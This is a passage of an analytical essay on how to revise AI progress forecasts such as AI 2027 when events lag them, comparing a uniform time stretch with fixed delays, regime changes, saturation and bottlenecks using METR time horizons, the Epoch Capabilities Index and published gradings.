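# Can a slowdown in AI progress be treated as a simple time stretch?

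## What it means to stretch an AI forecast

An AI forecast states what AI systems will be able to do and roughly when. Some forecasters give a date for a single milestone, such as machines outperforming people at every task. Others describe a path of intermediate steps that can be checked against events as they happen. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates, and that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell how well calibrated its methods are. So forecasters have had little practice at repairing a path that has started to go wrong.

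Suppose a forecaster wrote such a path ten months ago, and AI has since covered only six and a half months' worth of it, or 65% of the expected pace. The next big milestone lies another 20 months along the path. What date should she now give for that milestone?

The simplest way to stretch an AI forecast is to keep its path and assume slower progress along it. If a milestone is 20 months of forecast progress away and progress runs at 65% of the forecast speed, reaching it takes 20 ÷ 0.65 months, or about 31. But the same record also fits a single early setback that delayed progress by three and a half months and is now over. In that case, the milestone is 20 months away. We can't tell from the 65% figure which explanation is right, because both produce it.

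### Five readings of one shortfall

Forecasters call the 65% a pace multiplier, which is actual progress divided by forecast progress over the same period. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as forecast.

A **time stretch** keeps the forecast's path and order of events, and multiplies all the remaining durations by one constant. For example, if a crew building a house works at 65% of the planned speed on every task, the walls, the wiring and the plastering will each take about half as long again as planned. A uniform slowdown is a strong assumption, because whatever slowed the foundations must also slow the plastering by the same proportion.

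A **fixed delay** is a one-off loss of time, after which work continues at the planned speed. If a flood closes a building site for six weeks, the house will be finished six weeks late, whether it needed another month of work or another year.

A **regime change** is a lasting change in the rate or form of growth that starts at some date. For example, if half of a builder's crew leaves for good in June, work goes to plan until then and more slowly afterward, so the average pace over the year describes neither period. A regime change can also speed up the work, as when the builder hires more people.

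**Saturation** means that growth flattens as it nears a ceiling. A beginning runner may take ten minutes off a 10-kilometre time in the first year and ten seconds in the fifth. By then the runner has already made most of the possible improvement, so the fifth year is not a slower repeat of the first.

A **bottleneck lag** occurs when one input, or one kind of task, falls behind while the others stay on schedule. For example, a house may have finished walls and a roof but still be waiting for windows from a supplier. The average pace of construction is then close to meaningless, because the move-in date depends on the windows.

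### The yardsticks

All of this requires a way to measure AI progress. Many of the measures grow exponentially, meaning they multiply by the same factor in each equal period of time. The most convenient way to state their speed is the doubling time. Changes in doubling time that look small matter a lot. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every three and a half months grows nearly elevenfold.

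The best-known quantity of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR first works out how long skilled people need for each of over a hundred software tasks. For each AI agent, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time a task takes. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. It describes how hard a task is rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may still fail some two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on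 the rest.

The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are cleaner than most paid work. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A second yardstick, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, covers more ground. AI researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a score at the end. One benchmark is only informative for a while: early models score close to zero, later ones close to 100%, and the useful stretch in between may last a few years or a few months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

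score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise, and σ an S-shaped function that turns any number into something between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a steepness of 1, a model one unit better scores about 73%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

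The formula doesn't include time or computing power, so the leading models' steady gain of 0.55 units a year comes from the data and isn't built into the method. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method, on a rescaled range, for the ECI. The scale also lines up fairly well with METR's, since a steady gain in capability units goes with exponential growth in the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). "Points per year" on the ECI and "doublings per year" of the time horizon therefore describe roughly the same movement.

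A single number is only a rough measure because it hides uneven progress across tasks. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. An index like this could climb on schedule while one important kind of task fell behind, which is a bottleneck lag.

The last yardstick measures the inputs to AI development. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute multiplies that by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a company uses four times as much training compute, and its new algorithms need only a third as much to reach the same ability, its effective compute has risen twelvefold.

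Some forecasters convert directly between effective compute and the ECI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe such a model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In it, each tenfold rise in training compute adds the same number of ECI points, and better software adds more. They took 161 points as the level in August 2026 and 15 points a year as the current rate. They acknowledge that effective compute always depends on a measure like the ECI, because nobody can call a method "more efficient" without some measure of equal ability. They also call the idea of one number for training compute "increasingly fraught".

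### AI 2027 and the two meanings of "slowdown"

The forecast that people have checked most closely in this way is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published on 3 April 2025 about how AI might develop over the following years, with numbers attached. It follows a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. In the story, stumbling AI agents appear in 2025 and improve through 2026. In 2027 AI becomes good enough at coding to speed up AI research itself, and within about a year AI far surpasses people. The writers, most of them from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wanted predictions concrete enough for others to judge later who had been right.

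The group has compared events with the scenario ever since. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) describes the method. Forecasters write a detailed path, wait, and then check whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If events are on track, they estimate the speed and adjust the rest of the path to be faster or slower. This adjustment is a time stretch. The check would justify the stretch, but it is much harder to do, because it requires judging the shape of the path when only the first part is visible.

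The February grading put progress on the scenario's numerical predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace. This figure compares AI progress only with the scenario, and the evidence suggests that progress has not slowed relative to its own past pace.

Progress can be slower than forecast and still faster than in the past. Suppose a time horizon used to double every seven months, a forecaster expects it to speed up to a doubling every three months, and it actually doubles every four. Over a year, it doubles three times instead of the four she expected, a pace multiplier of 0.75, while the old trend would have produced only 1.7 doublings. Progress is a quarter slower than the forecast and 75% faster than the past. This can happen to any forecast that includes an acceleration, and *AI 2027* includes a large one because its story depends on AI helping to build better AI. Progress can also slow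 down and still be exactly on schedule, if the forecaster expected it to slow.

The real figures are close to the invented ones. In April, two months after the 65% grade, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the current doubling time at four to four and a half months. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, gives seven months as the original doubling time and notes that the ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several candidate curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

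More recently, METR spent 11 weeks examining AI development at one company, Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, so the previous pace was already the fast one. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to the evaluators. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, but none of these figures indicates a slowdown.

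Another reason not to make too much of a multiplier below 1 is that *AI 2027* was never its writers' middle estimate, and they expected events to run somewhat behind it. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but that later years were together more likely. Scott Alexander, one of the five writers, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

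(In policy debates "slowdown" also means that companies or governments hold development back on purpose. One of the two endings of *AI 2027* bears that name. It is a decision and not a measurement, and the word doesn't have that sense in what follows.)

### Same past, different futures

In the opening example, the forecaster who stretches the forecast and the one who assumes a fixed delay agree about the past ten months. For a step six months further along the path, the first expects a wait of about nine months and the second expects six. They differ by 11 months for the milestone at 20 months, and by almost two years for one at 40 months. The choice of reading therefore matters more for later steps, which are usually the ones people care about in AI forecasts.

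The gap can be even wider when it depends on which growth rate will last. *METR Time Horizons* extends the same record in three ways: at the old doubling time of seven months, at the newer one of three and a half months, and at a fast rate that gives way to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. Going from a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure, to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which is about two years at the fast rate and about four at the slow one. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's middle estimate was that the Automated Coder requires a horizon of one working year at 80% reliability. The Automated Coder is the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

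In February, the AI Futures Project stretched *AI 2027* to 65% of its original pace. In the stretched forecast, the takeoff, meaning the period from full automation of coding to AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, a regime change in the inputs. Adjusting for this shifted the takeoff to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Both calculations used the same grading of 2025.

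Sarma and colleagues advise governments to tie their reassessments to observable events, such as AI that completes several-week software projects unaided, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. That is sensible whichever reading is right, but how long a government has to prepare before such an event depends on the reading.

In November 2026, one of the scenario's later steps seems to have come early. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate for Anthropic to calculate that AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which they place five months ahead of *AI 2027*. As recently as August, AI's help with software research had been among the measures furthest behind the scenario. The two quantities aren't identical, and the new figure covers only one company and is at least as uncertain as METR's estimate. A time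 stretch keeps events in the same order and delays them all in the same proportion. If this acceleration really arrived early while other measures were late, no single multiplier fits the record.

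## How AI forecasts have scored against events

The AI Futures Project's grading method is a time stretch. The group writes a detailed path, waits, compares it with events, and speeds up or slows down the rest of the path. It has applied this method to *AI 2027* twice, in February and August 2026.

Changing a scenario's speed can only correct it if its path leads to the right places, but the method includes no numerical rule for deciding whether events are still following that path. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who did the first grading for the AI Futures Project, checked the scenario's 2025 passages one by one and found that most held up. Companies did advertise AI agents as personal assistants, those agents did struggle to find regular users, and coding agents quickly became a real business. But the scenario gives its leading company a head start of three to nine months over its rivals,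 and the two forecasters estimated the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less. A reader of the project's blog added that companies now seem to release their best models within about a month, while the scenario had suggested they would keep them internal for much longer. The forecasters agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it. Slowing the scenario down fixes neither mismatch, because it would still describe a race with a clear leader.

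### How to compute a pace multiplier

For the numerical predictions, the grader looks up when the scenario reaches the value that the real world has reached, and compares that date with the real one. Both dates count from April 2025, when the scenario came out:

pace multiplier = (date in the scenario − April 2025) ÷ (actual date − April 2025)

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. Growth that took two to three months in the scenario took six months in reality, which gives a multiplier between a third and a half. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland gave the score as 44%.

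The formula is easy to apply, but it needs an accurate starting value. If the scenario's figure for April 2025 was too high, the real value spends the first months climbing to a level the forecasters thought it had already passed, and the multiplier comes out close to zero however fast it rises. In the first grading, this happened with one of the most important indicators.

### The first grading

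Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events through the end of 2025, its first nine months. Overall progress ran at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on how they averaged the categories of prediction, and they settled on roughly 65%. The individual results vary much more.

| Indicator | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | far behind |
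| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | two versions of the curve | | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | starting value set too high | late-2025 estimate close to that starting value | 0.17 |
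| Computing power | | largest training run possibly behind | mostly on pace |

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and the forecasters expected it to rise 13 percentage points by the middle of the year, but it rose 2.5.

The time horizon has two scores because the forecast has two versions. The graph of time horizon growth published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Against that erroneous curve, which many people saw, progress ran at 0.66 of the expected pace. Against a typical curve from the team's April 2025 model, among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, it ran at 1.04. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that their newer model would have given a score in between. The measure also changed during the year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take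 people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, so the graders had to adjust their curve. In April 2026 the team still called the time horizon its best single piece of evidence about automated coding. On that measure, AI was either on schedule or a third behind, depending on which curve counts as the forecast, and new data about AI can't settle that choice.

The speed-up of software research, which the team calls uplift, has the worst score and the most misleading one. When the team wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its randomized trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. The trial led the forecasters to lower their estimate of where uplift had stood at the start. Their estimate for late 2025 then landed about where they had originally placed April 2025. As Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts, the slope of the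 line is similar to what they expected, but the whole line sits lower. (Lifland's comment there words the score as 17% slower than predicted, which would make it 0.83. Kokotajlo's account, and the team's later remark that uplift scored far below everything else, only fit 0.17.)

A score of 0.17 after nine or ten months means a lag of about eight months. If Kokotajlo is right about the slope, the lag will stay that long, and the score will rise to 0.56 after a year and a half and 0.78 after three years without anything speeding up. This looks much more like a fixed delay than a slow pace, but it is counted as a slow pace in the 65% figure.

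*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside comparison from that autumn, put progress over the same months roughly one month behind the scenario. Losing one month out of six is also a pace of about 83%, but a reader who hears "one month behind" will push every later date back by a month.

### From 65% to dates

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calculates the stretched date in a footnote by dividing the time from April 2025 to the forecast event by the multiplier, then adding the result to April 2025.

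In *AI 2027* the takeoff fills the year 2027, beginning one and three-quarter years after publication and ending after two and three-quarter years. Dividing these intervals by 0.65 gives 2.7 and 4.2 years, which moves the start to December 2027 and the end to the middle of 2029. These match the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo published, late 2027 and mid-2029. The choice of starting point can shift them a little. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues took the same 65% to mean full coding automation in 2028. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and stretching the time to March instead of January gives early 2028.

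Multiplying the whole timeline by one constant also lengthens the takeoff, from 12 months to about 18. This is perhaps the least secure part of the result. The graders measured months before the takeoff, when people did nearly all of the research. Those months are weak evidence for the speed of a period in which, according to the scenario, AI does most of it. Kokotajlo didn't adopt the longer takeoff as his own view. At the time of the grading, his middle estimate for the takeoff was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

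A constant multiplier can't account for the slower growth of training compute and research staff that the team expected, so they then replaced the pure stretch with the AI Futures Model, their simulation of AI development. They first tuned the model, with no slowdown in inputs, until its takeoff matched the stretched dates. When they added the slowdown, the model's takeoff started in mid-2028 and ended in mid-2030.

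The adjustment is bigger than it looks. At the end of 2025, after nine months at 65%, about 15 months of the scenario remained before full coding automation. A start in mid-2028 allows two and a half years for those 15 months, so the adjusted forecast has AI moving at about half the scenario's speed from then on. The takeoff grows to two years, which is also half speed. In other words, the forecasters measured 65% and forecast about 50%, because they had a reason to expect the future to be slower than the part they had measured. (The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making hardware, which would shorten its takeoff, so the true adjustment may be smaller.)

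### The August regrading

Six months later the team graded the scenario again. They found a pace of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They used 75% to calculate dates, which puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also gave a date of early 2028 for a pace of 60%.

Only part of the rise in AI's measured pace between the two gradings, from 65% to 75% of the scenario's, comes from events. By the spring, according to Lifland's comment on Second Thoughts, the leading companies' valuations were close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026, and revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. But the team had also changed what it was averaging. It removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 computing-power figures. The benchmark scores included the SWE-bench miss, so dropping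 them should raise the average, while the computing-power figures had mostly been on schedule. The team skipped the computing budget of China's leading company because it had too little data. It also replaced its single uplift figure with two estimates, one for tools available to the public and one for tools inside the companies.

Two measures trailed far behind the rest: uplift and public salience, meaning how much the public has AI on its mind. Uplift trailed partly because of its starting value. The forecasters wrote that this reflects a real way in which events are behind schedule, but that it makes "pace" a less natural description. They called public salience their biggest predictive error. The opinion survey they had chosen to track it showed no progress.

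In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the team wondered whether the average should have included salience, since attention doesn't make AI improve faster. Without salience, the pace would have been higher and the dates earlier. A commenter agreed but objected to the forecasters' remark that AI did seem much more salient to them than a year before. People who work on AI hear mostly from others who care about it, the commenter argued, so their impression deserves less trust than the survey. The team member accepted that a chosen metric should count for more than an impression.

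The qualitative results were mixed this time. The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", closely matched events. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and puts great effort into acquiring computing power. The team saw no sign of this, although the scenario's estimates of China's share of the world's computing power and of how far its models trail American ones still seemed reasonable. In the scenario, the leading company is also secure against professional cybercrime groups by then, but the team judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was. A time stretch treats such events as delayed, but some may never happen, and a pace multiplier cannot represent that.

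### Forecast dates that moved both ways

The forecasters have also made large changes to their own estimates of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists their dates back to 2018. The dates are medians, so each forecaster thought the milestone equally likely to come before or after the date given.

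When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's 2031. By August 2025 Kokotajlo had moved to the end of 2029, and by January 2026 to December 2030. Lifland moved to 2033 in July, to 2035 in November, and stayed at the start of that year in January. (Several newspapers reported a larger retreat than this, because they compared the single most likely year from the old forecast with the median of the new one.)

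A time stretch would have moved the dates by nearly the same amount. If we treat "2028" and "2031" as the middle of those years and divide the waiting times by 0.65, Kokotajlo's date becomes the spring of 2030 and Lifland's the end of 2034. The match is probably mostly a coincidence, because the grading didn't exist yet and Lifland's stated reasons were corrections to the team's older model, METR's trial with developers, and the first results of the new model.

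The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for expert-level AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The 65% figure hadn't changed, and Kokotajlo and colleagues cite it in the same post as a sign that things were close to being on track. The dates moved because the forecasters had changed their view of the current trend and of how far AI still had to go. They cut their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling every four months, lowering that requirement alone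 moves the forecast about six months earlier.

In August the dates moved slightly earlier again. A reader of the AI Futures Project's charts quoted Kokotajlo's new median for expert-level AI as November 2028, and noted that his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028 in the same update. A single factor applied to a single path can't move the median earlier and the most likely year later. Both can happen at once because the early dates become less likely as 2027 gets near, while the late ones become less likely because progress is fast.

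### Other forecasts with a score

*AI 2027* is one scenario by a handful of people, so other scored forecasts are a useful check on its grading results. The largest is a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI to the public. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

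The survey asked only for end-of-year values, so there is no dated scenario to compare events with. But dividing the actual gain by the gain the median respondent expected gives a similar multiplier. Revenue grows exponentially, so its figure below is a ratio of doublings.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
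| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.52 |
| Americans who name computers or technological advancement as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

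The last column averages 1.05, which makes the respondents' forecasts for 2025 look almost perfect even though many of them were wrong. The respondents were right on two benchmarks, too optimistic on one and too pessimistic on two. They also missed revenue by a factor of nearly two and expected a rise in public concern that mostly didn't happen.

Starting values matter here too. OpenAI's model o3 appeared while the survey was open and raised several of the best scores, so some respondents worked from a SWE-bench score of 55% rather than 71.7%. From the lower figure, the multiplier is 0.78. The survey's revenue baseline was also out of date because it used OpenAI's figure for August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied the baseline by two or three, but revenue grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given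 only $19 billion. Respondents were also overconfident about revenue. The ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the true figure did so only 58% of the time, against 70% to 87% on the benchmarks.

Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. Epoch AI explains that people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about how much those scores have to do with automating real work. It says this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation to take decades. If so, a year of accurate benchmark forecasts gives little support to anyone's predicted date for human-level machines.

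Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her answers had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She made new predictions in mid-January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The longest horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

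Cotra's January forecast was out of date within a few weeks. In February METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence (2026) Cotra called her January figures much too conservative. She had forecast growth from five hours to 24 by the end of the year, which takes 2.3 doublings, and AI had completed 1.3 of them with ten months left. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, which is at least 4.3 doublings from the same start, or nearly twice the pace she had forecast in January. The measurement was rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she warned against taking the exact figure literally. She revised her forecast anyway because the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours.

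Cotra's forecast erred in the opposite direction from *AI 2027*'s, because it followed the long-run trend and progress was faster. She corrected it by dropping the old growth rate, which is a regime change, and she didn't multiply the old path by a new constant either. She expected METR to have trouble building tasks long enough to check her new figure, and METR's present tasks can't settle whether it is right.

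In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's predictions. Three were on track in June 2026: models that outperform college graduates at knowledge work, the growth of effective compute, and investment in data centers, which had exceeded the essay's forecast. One was wrong, two were open, and two were too far in the future to grade. The grader runs a website on the subject, used Claude for much of the research and drafting, and set out in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

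The one wrong prediction was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade while the leading American companies kept their methods to themselves. The scorecard puts open Chinese models just three to six months behind the best closed ones. A commenter thought the verdict too harsh, arguing that open models are still far behind and that investors clearly believe closed models have a lasting advantage. The grader conceded that the margin wasn't huge. Grading predictions right or wrong can show that events went in a different direction, which a multiplier for how slowly they happened can't.

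Aschenbrenner's path had AI companies earning revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year by then, but the highest estimate the scorecard cites is $60 billion. The same few companies' revenue was slightly ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast and nearly double what the AI Digest respondents had forecast. A pace multiplier therefore depends as much on the forecast as on AI, and a multiplier calculated from one forecast can't be applied to another.

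### Can such different measures share one multiplier?

Lifland and Kokotajlo average the 15 numerical predictions within each category first and then across the categories, which gives a pace of about 65% for 2025. Treating all 15 equally would give 75% (the mean) or 84% (the median). They don't do this because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which would then make up nearly half of the score. Their main uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of computing power produces, and they can measure ability directly.

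That is a sensible reason, but the choice still moves the end of the takeoff by a year and a half, even with the same scenario and events. At 58%, the bottom of their range, the stretched takeoff runs from the spring of 2028 to the end of 2029. At 84%, it runs from the spring of 2027 to the middle of 2028.

Averaging makes sense if the indicators are noisy readings of one underlying speed, and some of their disagreement looks like noise. Valuations jump when a company raises money, and this one went from 44% of the expected pace to about on schedule within months. The scorecard for *Situational Awareness* cites an audit by Nathan Delisle, who found Aschenbrenner's forecast of effective compute roughly right, at about a tenfold rise per year. But single launches landed up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend, which is six months of progress at that rate. The shortfall in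 the first grading was about three months (35% of nine months), so one model released a little early or late could account for a gap of that size on any single measure.

The remaining disagreement doesn't look like noise, and averaging more indicators won't remove it. Uplift scores low because its starting value was wrong. Salience scores low because the public has other worries, and salience has no bearing on how fast AI improves. The time horizon has two scores because of an error in a graph. Each needs a different correction, and none of those corrections is to slow the whole timeline.

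People also disagree about which indicators matter for the date they want to know. The post on Second Thoughts that prompted the exchange with Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that uplift is the most important part of the forecast, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and that the 65% mostly reflected indicators such as benchmark scores and data-center construction. Kokotajlo answered that revenue, which was ahead of schedule, is fairly direct evidence of real-world ability. Readers of the August update doubted this. One pointed out that companies can sell more of the same AI without making it better, and that competition can hold revenue down while ability rises. The team's revenue model also ignores changes in profit margins and in how much computing power companies devote to serving customers.

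I think the critics are right about the weighting, at least for the Automated Coder. That milestone is about software work, so the time horizon and uplift should count for much more than a valuation or an opinion survey. But the scores for the time horizon and uplift are also the least certain.

Kokotajlo gives the stretch little weight. In August, his three other methods for dating the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same answer. The stretch at 75% pointed to mid-2027, and he moved his forecast one month earlier to account for it.

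## Telling a stretch from a delay, a new growth rate, a ceiling or a bottleneck

Dividing the remaining time by 0.75 gives the right date only if AI keeps progressing at 75% of the scenario's speed. If the lag has stopped growing, the same grading implies an earlier date, and if a slowdown began partway through the graded period, it implies a later one. Writing each case as a formula shows how far apart the dates are and what a forecaster would have to observe to tell the cases apart.

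### The five readings as formulas

Let t be the number of months since a forecast came out, and f(t) the level it predicts for month t, for example a time horizon or a company's revenue. If f always rises, each level AI reaches matches exactly one month of the forecast, which is AI's position on the path. The pace multiplier is the position divided by t. In the opening example, AI's position in month 10 is 6.5, so its lag is 3.5 months.

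Project managers do the same with late projects and call it "earned schedule". The older method uses the ratio of work done to work planned, which fails near the end of a job. Once a project is finished, all the planned work is done, so the ratio returns to 1 even if the project is a year late. Counting in months avoids this problem, which also affects benchmark scores because an early model and a late one can both end up near 100%.

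Under a time stretch with constant k, the actual level in month t is f(kt). The position is kt, so the multiplier, kt divided by t, is k in every month.

Under a fixed delay of d months, the level is f(t − d) once the delay is over, and the multiplier is (t − d)/t = 1 − d/t. With a three-month delay, the multiplier is 0.5 after six months and 0.9 after 30 months, although the lag never changes.

If a regime change happens in month s, the position moves at speed 1 until then and at speed r afterward. The multiplier after the change is r + (1 − r)s/t, which slowly approaches r as t grows. If the speed halves after month 12, the multiplier is still 0.75 in month 24, even though the speed has been 0.5 for a year.

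Saturation needs an assumption about the shape of the curve. Suppose the forecast has a quantity doubling every four months without end, while the real quantity follows a logistic S-curve that starts at nearly the same speed and has a ceiling at 32 times the starting value. The lag in months is then

lag = 4 × log₂(1 + (2^(t/4) − 1) ÷ 32).

That comes to less than a month in month 9, about two months in month 16 and eleven in month 30. The ceiling is five doublings up, so the position can never pass month 20, and the multiplier eventually falls towards 0 as 20/t. Early on, this pattern is very hard to tell from progress on schedule, which is one reason ceilings are hard to estimate.

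Under a bottleneck lag, each indicator has its own forecast path and its own speed, so a single multiplier is only an average.

| Reading | Actual level in month t | Pace multiplier as time passes | When a milestone due in month T arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time stretch | f(kt) | stays at k | T/k |
| Fixed delay | f(t − d) | 1 − d/t, rising towards 1 | T + d |
| Regime change in month s | f(t) until s, then f(s + r(t − s)) | drifts from 1 towards r | s + (T − s)/r, for T after s |
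| Saturation | bends away from f(t) towards a ceiling | falls towards 0 | later and later, or never if it lies above the ceiling |
| Bottleneck lag | fᵢ(kᵢt) for each indicator i | a different constant for each indicator | T divided by the speed of the slowest indicator it needs |

If the forecast is a plain exponential, a one-off delay looks exactly like a starting value that was too high, because pushing the curve back by one doubling time halves its value at every date. This is why AI's speed-up of software research, whose starting value *AI 2027* overestimated, behaves like a fixed delay. On a logarithmic chart, a delay gives a parallel line lower down, while a stretch gives a shallower line from the same starting point.

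Stretching a plain exponential is the same as lowering its growth rate from the first day. The two differ when the forecast accelerates, as the one in *AI 2027* does. Suppose a forecast has the doubling time shrinking from four months to two over a year. If progress runs at 0.65 times the forecast pace, a stretch has the doubling time shrinking from about six months to about three over a year and a half. A forecaster who lengthened the doubling times but left the acceleration on its original dates would predict faster progress than the stretch does.

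### When a stretch is exact

There is a case in which stretching a forecast is exactly right. Suppose the speed of progress depends only on the level AI has already reached:

dx/dt = g(x).

Here x is the level and g can be any reasonably smooth function. It can include feedback, such as AI that speeds up its own development, or a sharp acceleration past some level. If every rate is multiplied by k, the equation becomes dy/dt = k·g(y), and with the same starting value its solution is y(t) = x(kt). By the chain rule, the derivative of x(kt) is k times the derivative of x at kt, which is k·g(x(kt)), as the slowed equation requires. The slowed world passes through the same states as the original in the same order, but takes 1/k times as long to reach each one.

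The argument still works if x is a list of quantities, such as chips, researchers and algorithms, as long as the same k multiplies all their rates. Mathematicians call such a system autonomous, meaning that the date has no effect of its own. For the same reason, if everything stops for d months and then resumes from where it stopped, the result is exactly a delay of d months.

So a stretch needs one common slowdown factor and no dependence on the calendar. A two-variable example shows what happens when the factor isn't common. Let x be computing power and y the quality of the software, both starting at 0. Computing power grows by one unit a month, and software improves at a rate equal to x, because researchers with more chips can run more experiments. After t months, the forecast is x = t and y = t²/2.

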